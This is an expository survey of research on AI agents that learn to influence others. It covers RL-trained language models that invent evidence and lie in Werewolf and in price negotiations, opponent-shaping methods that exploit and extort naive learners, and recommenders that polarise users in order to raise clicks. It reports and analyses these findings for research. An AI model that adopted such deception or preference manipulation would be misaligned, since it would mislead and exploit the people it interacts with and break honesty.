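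The trained crewmates accused players by name and described suspicious movements, such as leaving the room where the body lay. They also invented evidence. The speaking reward depends on whether listeners suspect the right player, not on whether the message is true, so a false story about the real impostor earns as much as an honest one. Sarkar and colleagues don't know whether the unsupported claims come from a small model's poor recall or would persist in larger models. They compare the messages with the untrained model's, so it is unclear how much the speaking reward contributed.

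Impostors learned to accuse somebody else and to imitate the way crewmates talked, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Untrained impostors playing against strong crewmates did this too, but less often. Language models can pick up a style of speech from the conversation they are in, so impostors could already use this tactic before training, and reward strengthened it.

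When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes also learned a strategy that needed no persuasion. They stayed silent and voted out the one player who talked, the impostor. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed.

In Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, the reward depends on the next player's likely reply. For each turn, a language model writes three replies that would help the speaker and three that would hurt. A second model rewrites the speaker's message, and its reward is

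Σ log P(helpful reply) − Σ log P(harmful reply)

A third model, which does not take part in the game, estimates these probabilities. The same reward trains honest villagers and deceptive werewolves.

In Werewolf, where a hidden minority tries to outlast the villagers, the rewriting raised one agent's win rate on the werewolf side from 72.8% to 84.2%. In Avalon, a similar game of secret loyalties, it raised another agent's win rate on the evil side from 16.0% to 30.9%. In One Night Werewolf, the same agent's werewolf win rate barely changed, from 40.0% to 39.6%.

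### When winning is the only reward

These studies reward agents directly for influencing others. *AI Deception* describes a field called deceptive RL, in which designers give agents the explicit objective of misleading an observer. Rewarding agents only for the game's result is a stronger test of whether they discover deception themselves.

*One Model, All Roles* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play every role in Werewolf, with a reward based on which team won. As a werewolf, the model increasingly posed as a villager with a plausible role, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end had posed this way in about 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. This doesn't prove that posing kept them alive, since werewolves who last longer may also have more chances to pose.

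Rewarding agents only for winning has worked less reliably elsewhere. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player in each of several games and kept the other players fixed. In Werewolf, the trained player's average reward, equivalent to its win rate, peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Agents learned to steer votes more dependably when they were rewarded for their effect on other players' decisions.

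The rules of Werewolf require werewolves to hide who they are, and a language model's pretraining text already includes descriptions of such games. Training with reward can make the model better at hiding its role, but a convincing lie in Werewolf is weak evidence that the model learned to lie from reward.

### Deception that was already there

Many language models deceive in games without any training on those games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), off-the-shelf models played Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe in which players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves at the same time. The models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack. Some of these promises may have been sincere when made, so the figure does not measure how often the models lied.

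Earlier Diplomacy systems don't show that reward teaches agents to use deceptive language either. CICERO, which reached competitive human-level play in 2022, used reinforcement learning to choose its moves, but its dialogue drew on records of human games. Sarkar and colleagues note that its reinforcement learning component did not directly control the messages.

In business negotiations, *PieArena* (2026) found lie rates from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived in more than 84% of cases by default. Giving them explicit permission increased fabrication but did not help them win. Studies of learned deception therefore need to measure the same model before and after training.

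### Training negotiators on profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) made that comparison in simulated bargaining. Suppose a seller can get $1 for a bag of rice elsewhere and a buyer would pay up to $2. Any price in between benefits both, and the $1 gap is the surplus they can share. In each of up to six rounds, both sides send a price and a message. Once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two.

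The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit and had another language model, GPT-5.2, rate honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.01 and 1.26 in all five untrained models, which usually meant misleading claims that were technically true. This did not help it get better prices. It took only 28–42% of the surplus on average, partly because it opened with softer offers and conceded more.

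The researchers then used RL to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding it for its own share of the surplus and not for deception. Trained as a buyer, it lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, or 45 cents in the rice example. Trained as a seller, it raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the RL method. With the more aggressive method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average when it traded. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller, and scores from a second judge model also fell.

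This is better evidence than the Werewolf results that reward increases deception, because honest bargaining was possible and the same model had been more honest before training. But the scores don't show how much the false messages contributed to the better prices. In one example from a version that trained both sides together, the messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training, and only the offers had become more extreme.

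In a test without messages, the trained buyer's price advantage fell from 21.7% of the surplus to 1.2%, so its gain depended on what it wrote. The trained seller kept its price advantage in the deals it made, but it reached a deal in only 2.5% of negotiations, down from 63%. Its high prices came from aggressive offers, which buyers rarely accepted without messages. Both models had learned to bargain with messages, so some of the change may be due to the unfamiliar format.

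When one model trained against itself as both buyer and seller, prices favoured the seller instead of splitting the surplus evenly. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the two sides' total surplus fell by up to 14 percentage points.

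## How agents learn to steer other learners

In opponent shaping, an agent interacts repeatedly with other learners and learns to act so that they update their behaviour in ways that benefit the agent. Researchers use "opponent" for any other learner, including a potential partner.

### Naive learners

Most research on shaping uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these rewards, with the row player's first:

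| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so defecting always scores higher within a round, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, a player can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by responding to the other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, the best-known way to do this, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

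The agents in this study remember one round. Each agent's policy is therefore just five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Let θ¹ and θ² be the two policies and V¹(θ¹, θ²) the first agent's expected return. A naive learner treats the other policy as fixed and takes a small step that improves its own return:

change in θ¹ = δ ∇₁V¹

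The gradient ∇₁V¹ measures how a small change in each number in θ¹ affects the return, and δ is the step size. When two naive learners meet, each wrongly treats the other as fixed. Over 50 training runs, such pairs averaged −1.98 a round, almost the same as constant mutual defection.

### Looking one learning step ahead

The method that Foerster and colleagues propose, known as LOLA, evaluates the agent's return after the other agent's next learning step, Δθ². If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

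V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹

The last term is the expected change in the other policy multiplied by what that change is worth to the first agent. If the other agent is a naive learner with step size η, then Δθ² = η ∇₂V². This step depends on θ¹, so the first agent can influence it. Foerster and colleagues substitute it into the expansion and differentiate with respect to θ¹, ignoring the dependence of ∇₂V¹ on θ¹:

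change in θ¹ = δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The added part, the shaping term, is large when the first agent has much to gain from a change in the other's policy and its own policy strongly affects which way the other learns. If the other agent is not learning, η is zero and the term disappears.

A simplified version of the dilemma shows the effect. Suppose the second player moves first and cooperates with probability y, and the first player returns cooperation with probability x but never cooperates after a defection. Their expected rewards are

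V¹ = −2 + 2y − xy

V² = −2 + 2xy − y

For a naive first player, the gradient is −y, because returning a favour only lowers its payoff. The second player's gradient is 2x − 1, so it learns to cooperate more whenever x is above one half. LOLA's shaping term adds 2η(2 − x) to the first player's gradient. With x, y and η all at 0.5, the naive gradient is −0.5, so the naive learner stops returning favours. The LOLA gradient is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the LOLA learner returns more of them.

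In the full game, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive pairs, and averaged −1.06 a round. In a separate set of runs, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive learner. The naive learner averaged −1.54, better than the −1.99 it got against another naive learner.

LOLA needs to know the other agent's policy, but Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to estimate it from past moves. They used a grid game in which two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. About 80% of the coins the agents took were their own colour when they knew each other's policies, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate them.

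LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return. This can lead to heavy losses in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. In the version used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither does. Going straight teaches a naive learner to swerve, but two LOLA agents both kept going straight and averaged −85.96.

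### Treating a whole learning run as one game

Lu and colleagues developed a shaping method that doesn't require the other agent's learning rule. It turns the other agent's entire learning run into a single, larger game:

1. Both agents play an episode with fixed policies.
2. The other agent updates its policy by whatever rule it uses.
3. The shaper observes what happened and chooses its policy for the next episode.
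4. After 100 episodes, training adjusts how the shaper makes these choices, according to its total reward over the whole run.

The other agent's learning rule is now part of the shaper's environment, so the shaper can learn by trial and error how the other agent responds. The shaper's horizon also covers the whole run, whereas LOLA's extends only one learning step ahead.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, better than the −1 each would get from mutual cooperation. The naive learner averaged −2.14, although it could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. The shaper played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating often enough, then switched repeatedly between defection and a more extortionate policy. The naive learner's updates were too small to keep up with these switches.

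The researchers tested whether the shaper was only exploiting slow learning by training it against an opponent that saw its next policy and calculated a near-optimal response. The shaper still averaged −0.71, with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. Such a strategy, which Press and Dyson described in 2012, ties the two players' rewards together in a fixed ratio that favours the extorter. The other player still does best by cooperating, but the extorter gets most of the benefit.

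When trained with a genetic algorithm, the shaper could exploit LOLA too, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. With PPO, a standard RL method, the two were almost level at −1.03 and −1.02. When two shapers trained together, they mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. They started against naive opponents, which were gradually replaced with other shapers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper could read the other agent's policy directly, though in the coin game it saw only past play. A more basic limitation is that training takes many complete learning runs. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object that this requires repeatedly resetting opponents to their starting point, which is unrealistic when interests conflict. A shaper could train against simulated learners, but its policy would then have to work on real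 ones.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplified the method to a single network that keeps its memory between episodes. In the coin game, the network earned 4.63 per episode while its naive co-player lost 3.35. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, it earned 22.44 and its co-player earned 21.49, compared with about 5.6 to 7 for players in the naive baselines. The earlier method of Lu and colleagues earned 15.49 in the same game while its co-player earned 23.88, so a shaper can help the other learner more than itself.

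### Advantage Alignment and reciprocal rewards

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a small change in ordinary RL. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. RL makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t with

A¹ₜ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A²ₜ

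where A²ₜ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.5 and benefits the other by 1.5, with βγ at 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 1, and the agent learns to help. If they add up to −2, the result is −2, and it learns not to.

The effect resembles tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues found a similar policy when they trained agents this way in the prisoner's dilemma. They also prove that LOLA's shaping term has a related form under certain conditions. The method assumes that the other agent chooses actions with higher expected returns more often, so changing those returns changes its behaviour. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models to make them both cooperative and hard to exploit.

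Zhou, Hong and Kao get a similar effect from an extra reward. Their agent keeps a running balance of how much another agent's actions have helped or harmed its expected return, minus its own effect on the other agent. It then earns

extra reward = balance × effect of its current action on the other agent

An agent that has a harm to repay earns a bonus for harming the other agent, and one that has a favour to repay earns a bonus for helping it. This reward depends on whether the effect is good or bad for the other agent, whereas the influence bonus of Jaques and colleagues rewards any change in behaviour.

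### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape how another learns. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, and they chose each move by writing a single letter.

The naive player's prompt contained the rules, the payoffs and both players' last moves. Training updated this player after every 20-round episode. The shaper's prompt also showed how often each outcome had occurred so far in the current trial of five episodes. Training updated the shaper only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward, so it could learn from how the other player changed during the trial.

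Mutual cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In Chicken, two swerving drivers get 2 each, a driver who goes straight past a swerving one gets 3 to the other's 1, and a crash costs both 5. These are the average rewards per round after training, over five training runs (ten for the naive pairs in Chicken):

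| Game | Two naive players | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

By the end, the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma almost always defected while its opponent almost always cooperated. The opponent had trained to increase its own reward but ended up with a tenth of what always defecting would have guaranteed it.

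Both players cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while, and let it decline slowly. The opponent did not recover, perhaps because a player that nearly always cooperates has few chances to discover that defecting earns a higher reward.

The shaper also had more information than its opponent, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To check, the researchers gave a naive player a count of the outcomes so far in each episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the player with the count averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but only 1.00 to 3.00 after the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves. The letters affect how often the untrained model picks each move, and this starting tendency had decided who won.

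The researchers used the same trick to vary the starting policy of the shaper's opponents, training a separate shaper against each one:

| Opponent's initial chance of cooperating or swerving | Prisoner's dilemma: shaper, opponent | Chicken: shaper, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 3.99, 0.01 | 3.00, 1.00 |
| About 50% | 3.95, 0.04 | 2.99, 1.01 |
| About 25% | 3.98, 0.07 | 2.95, 1.05 |

The opponent's starting policy had little effect on the final rewards, but the shaper reduced its own cooperation faster against opponents that began by cooperating often. Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that opponents inclined to defect need a longer spell of cooperation before a shaper can exploit them. In matching pennies, the shaper earned between 0.96 and 0.99 whatever the opponent's starting policy. The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for some opponents, so a single set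 might not have worked as well against all of them.

The same method produced cooperation when the shaper stood to gain from it. In Stag Hunt, two players get 4 each if both hunt a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets 0. Naive pairs settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the pair cooperated. The shaper then averaged 5.88 and its opponent 2.86, compared with 1 each for naive players.

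These experiments used one small model and games with two moves. The players could not talk, so the results do not show how shaping would work through persuasion.

### Groups with several shapers

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023) extended shaping to groups of three to five players. One shaper among naive learners usually increased the group's total reward, though in three-player games it also exploited the others. This gain was smaller in larger groups, especially in games where players benefit from cooperating only if most of the group cooperates.

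The effect of adding more shapers depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the group did best when about a third of its members were shapers. When most members were shapers, they exploited the remaining naive learners so heavily that the group's total reward fell. In Snowdrift, where everyone benefits if even one player clears the road, adding shapers raised the total because they left the shovelling to a naive learner, who could be worse off even as the total rose.

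Adding more shapers did not help in group versions of Stag Hunt or in a game about preserving a shared resource. Two shapers coordinated in groups of three but not in larger groups. In the groups of three, one shaper cooperated and the other defected.

### Shaping investment policies

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), Duque, Ciuca and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation of climate investment. They trained five companies and three investors over a simulated century. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Spending by one company lowers the risk for all of them.

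With the simulator's default settings, selfish agents did about as well as agents with strong incentives to invest for the common good, so there was no dilemma. The researchers therefore multiplied a parameter for the effectiveness of climate spending by 70. In this modified market, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than ordinary PPO. It reduced climate risk to the same level with less spending, because companies shared the cost and spent when it mattered most.

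This result doesn't show that one company could steer its rivals, because every agent used Advantage Alignment, with one set of learned parameters shared by all the companies and another shared by the investors. The PPO agents did not share parameters, because sharing made them do worse.

In the researchers' explanation, influence also plays a smaller part than the method's name suggests. Early in training, an agent's estimates of its future reward lag behind its improving policy, so its past advantages tend to be positive. The added term then works like a bonus for other agents' gains, which pushes all the agents towards cooperation before any of them has shaped another. A test with a single Advantage Alignment company among PPO learners would be better evidence of shaping.

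### Playing against a no-regret learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much a player can gain by knowing how its opponent learns. They call the informed player the optimizer. The answer depends on the learner's regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) defines this by holding the optimizer's moves fixed:

regret = total from the best single strategy in hindsight − total the learner earned

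A no-regret learner keeps its average regret per round heading towards zero as the game goes on.

The optimizer can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any such learner, under a mild condition on the game. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer could earn if it publicly committed to a strategy and the learner gave its best response. The optimizer plays that strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is clearly the learner's best, and waits for the learner to find that response.

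Many common methods allow the optimizer to do better still. Mean-based learners, which include the widely used Multiplicative Weights algorithm, mostly choose whichever action would have earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues exploit this in a game with these payoffs, the optimizer's first. The 0.02 here stands for a small bonus in their version:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
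| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose it plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for another 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest running total:

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 510 | 0 | −490 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −240 | −250 | 0 | Right |
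| 1,000 | −490 | 0 | 0 | |

The learner's best response to Bottom is Mid, but Mid did so badly in the first 500 rounds that its total payoff doesn't catch up with Right's until the end. So the learner plays Right for about 490 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each, an average of nearly 1 per round over the whole game.

The learner finishes with a total of about 0, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. But it would have earned about 490 more if it had played Mid in every round where it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner also keeps missed gains of this kind small. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer cannot get more than its Stackelberg value per round from such a learner in the long run. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner if it has only two actions or if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

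These limits help to interpret the language-model experiments, because all their games had two actions. The shapers earned 3.96 in that prisoner's dilemma, where the Stackelberg value is 1, and 0.99 in matching pennies, where it is 0. Their opponents therefore had high regret. A no-regret learning rule would have prevented exploitation on this scale in a long enough game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the same rule would also prevent lasting cooperation. A player who cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner gets 3 a round but, with the partner's moves held fixed, would have gotten 4 by defecting. Regret is calculated without counting the partner's likely retaliation, so every round of cooperation adds 1 to it. A no-regret learner would eventually defect almost all the time, even against a partner willing to cooperate.

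*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is computationally hard in general, a problem Deng and colleagues had left open. An optimizer may still find a profitable plan, even if it isn't the best one. Small gains can also remain where the theory rules out large ones. In a matching-pennies example in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), the extra gain grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, so the extra gain per round shrinks towards zero.

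### Changing beliefs or changing policies

A mean-based learner has beliefs in the sense used here because it chooses actions using running totals that estimate each action's worth. The optimizer profits by shifting those totals in its favor. The totals accurately record the past, so the learner's mistake is to treat them as a guide to the next round. Q-learners also act on such estimates.

The naive learners in the LOLA experiments are better described as having policies than beliefs. Each learner's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, none of which is an estimate of anything. Training changes these probabilities directly, so the shaper changes the learner's behavior without first changing its expectations.

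The language models are harder to classify, since a model could form expectations about the other player from its prompt. But the exploited player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated even though it could see the payoffs and the shaper's last defection. Defecting would have given it a higher payoff whatever the shaper did next, so a false belief about the shaper's next move cannot explain its choice. The simplest description is that the shaper had trained it into a habit of cooperating. An experimenter could test for a belief by telling the player what the shaper will do next and checking whether its move changes.

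## How recommender systems come to change what users want and believe

An opponent shaper gains reward by changing how another learner plays, and a recommender system can similarly gain reward by changing what its users like. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or chooses caused by what a system showed them. A recommender rewarded for engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, can increase its reward by finding items that suit its users better or by making those users easier to satisfy.

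### Matching users and changing them

These two routes can be hard to tell apart, even in a very simple model. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes as an arrow p and an item as an arrow q, both of length 1. The user's liking for the item is p · q, which runs from −1 to 1. After the user consumes the item, their tastes become

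new p = p + η (p · q) q, rescaled to length 1

where η measures how impressionable the user is. Tastes move towards items the user likes and away from items the user dislikes.

Suppose η is 0.5 and the user's liking for an item starts at a mild 0.2. Seeing the item once raises this to 0.29, and seeing it five times raises it to 0.84. After ten times it is above 0.99, close to the maximum. To please users in this model, the recommender therefore only has to find something they like slightly and keep showing it. The ratings it receives would rise just as they would if it were getting better at understanding the user. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that the model leaves out boredom, which would make so much repetition less effective.

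Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, describe the same difficulty in real systems. When a recommender keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the recommender has learned more about the users or the users have changed.

Long-horizon training credits both routes because it adds up engagement over time, and a click counts the same whatever led to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* writes the total as

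R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + R(a₃; θ₃) + …

where a is a recommendation and θ is the user's state of mind at that moment, including their preferences and beliefs. Each recommendation is worth whatever the current user thinks of it, and earlier recommendations help to determine who the current user is. The paper proves a result for users with two possible states of mind, where the recommender can cause a one-way change from the first to the second. If the changed user can bring in more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged user ever could, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to cause the change.

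Designers could instead reward a recommender for keeping users' tastes where they started, an objective Dean and Morgenstern also consider. If those initial tastes are known and the catalogue is varied enough, the recommender can choose a mix of items whose effects roughly cancel out. If the tastes are unknown, it has to learn them by showing users items, which changes their tastes a little.

### User tampering

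*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating its users' opinions as part of a plan to increase long-term engagement. The paper's causal argument starts with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records on the platform are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

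A causal diagram of the system therefore needs a variable for the user's interests, which the recommender can't see. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change their interests. This creates a belief channel that runs from recommendation to interests to later clicks to reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if the recommender can get more reward by changing interests.

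They use a stricter test for whether a recommender exploits user tampering. The test compares the recommender with the one that the same training would produce in a world where recommendations have no effect on preferences. The recommender exploits user tampering if the two would recommend different things in at least one situation.

Researchers have proposed remedies for agents that tamper with their own reward function, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most don't carry over to recommender systems. Several require that the hidden variable not affect what the agent observes, but a user's interests have to affect clicks or the recommender would have nothing to learn from. Another remedy would score recommendations by the clicks that a fixed model of the user predicts. This removes the reward for changing users, but someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep seeing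 too little of it.

To see whether a learner would find the strategy, they simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. There are five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The researchers also added a polarisation rule, inspired by studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. The reverse holds for right-wing users.

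Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by a fifth. Four right-wing posts raise that chance from 40% to the maximum of 75%, and bring in about 0.4 clicks on average. The remaining 26 posts, all left-wing, then bring in 19.5. If the system showed this user 30 left-wing posts instead, with no polarisation, it would get only 12 clicks.

The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.999. With left-wing users, it went through three phases:

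1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, though these users seldom clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts to users who were now more likely to click.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom the polarisation rule didn't affect, what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with kinds of user that were absent from its training.

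Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report retraining the recommender with the polarisation rule switched off, which is the comparison their definition requires. The middle phase is still good evidence of exploitation. By then the recommender had information about which side the user was on, and posts from the other side were worth showing mainly for their effect on later clicks. The recommender's different treatment of centrists is further evidence of it.

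They also compared it with a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one. The rule earned similar rewards, which they take as a sign that safer policies could do about as well. But its ten random choices would include about three posts from the opposing side, enough to raise the click rate from 40% to 69% in the example above. The simple rule's rewards therefore also came partly from polarised users, so the comparison doesn't show how much a recommender would earn without polarising anyone.

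Kasirzadeh and Evans chose basic Q-learning because, unlike the deep-learning versions that companies use, it provably converges on the best policy. Their simulation therefore shows that tampering increases reward under their rule and that a learner can discover this from clicks alone. It is weaker evidence about large commercial systems, which might never find such a strategy among millions of items.

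### Predicting a preference shift before deployment

Before deploying a new recommender, a company could try to estimate how it would change users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this with records of what earlier recommenders showed users and what the users chose.

A neural network trained on these records estimates a user's current preferences from the user's history. A formula then converts those preferences into a probability of choosing each item on the next list. Training improves the estimates by comparing these probabilities with actual choices. Nobody observes the preferences directly, so the method depends on the formula being roughly right.

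To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers run the network forward:

1. The new recommender produces a list of items.
2. The network estimates the user's preferences and simulates a choice from the list.
3. The program adds the list and the choice to the user's history.
4. The cycle repeats, and averaging many runs gives the expected drift in preferences.

A prediction of drift doesn't settle whether the drift is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining harmful shifts and instead name a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would happen if the recommender chose items at random, which they call the natural shift and use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then ask how much the user would have valued the same choices with safe preferences:

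distance from safety = engagement judged by actual preferences − engagement judged by safe preferences

If a feed turns a jazz fan into a fan of celebrity gossip, the gossip scores well under the user's new preferences but badly under their original ones, so the distance is large. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for its choices, based on the user's current, initial and natural preferences respectively.

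Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because with real people they could not have checked the estimated preferences against the truth. The simulated users adapt to the feed. What they see changes what they expect to see next, and they drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The influence therefore works through beliefs about the recommender itself. The researchers also made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave the recommender a reason to move people there. These are the total scores over a session when training used the true model of the users:

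| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender trained with long-horizon RL got the most engagement and drove users' preferences into one narrow region. By their original standards, those users gained nothing from what they ended up choosing. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less strongly.

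The penalised recommenders have the highest sums, but training rewarded them for high sums. The preferences themselves are better evidence. They stayed closer to the initial and natural preferences when the researchers penalised long-horizon RL, though the penalty reduced that recommender's engagement by about 30%.

A real company would have to rely on the learned model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on the learned model and scored them with the true one, the penalised recommender still scored much higher than the unpenalised one, by 15.52 to 3.36. However, the learned model overrated the unpenalised recommender in the table, estimating a sum of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, and positive scores on both measures of safety when the true scores were negative. It ranked the recommenders correctly, but a company that used it to approve any system above a fixed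 score could have approved a manipulative one.

### Preferences that would have changed anyway

Any penalty for changing users requires an account of how they would have changed otherwise, and path-specific objectives need one to set their default. A feed of random items is easy to simulate, but it would influence users too. Without a recommender, people would read a newspaper or talk to friends, which would also change their tastes.

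Ashton and Franklin accept that some shifts deserve a penalty but object to using random recommendations to identify them. Some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe site that slowly changed this taste would benefit them. A penalty on unnatural shifts would discourage the site from making that change.

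One proposal is for recommenders to learn meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. People can also care about how their preferences change, and may be glad to develop a taste through study but not through somebody else's scheme. A recommender that could predict its effect on a user might ask permission first, much as film classification warns viewers about what they will see.

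The proposal still requires predicting preference shifts, since a system can't ask permission for a change it doesn't predict. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might change a user's meta-preferences and then get permission for any action. They suggest that meta-preferences would be harder to change than preferences because they tend to be more stable, but nobody knows how much harder.

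*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* asks whether any choice of objective would avoid these problems. It compares eight, and assumes that the designer already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards turning people into users who are easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so it rewards winning people over by any means |
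| The user's at the start | Can hold people to views they have outgrown |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| The user's at each moment, with a ban on changing how preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The user's immediate reaction only | Still rewards clickbait |
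| One version of the user that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide which version that is |
| Every possible version of the user, compared with inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

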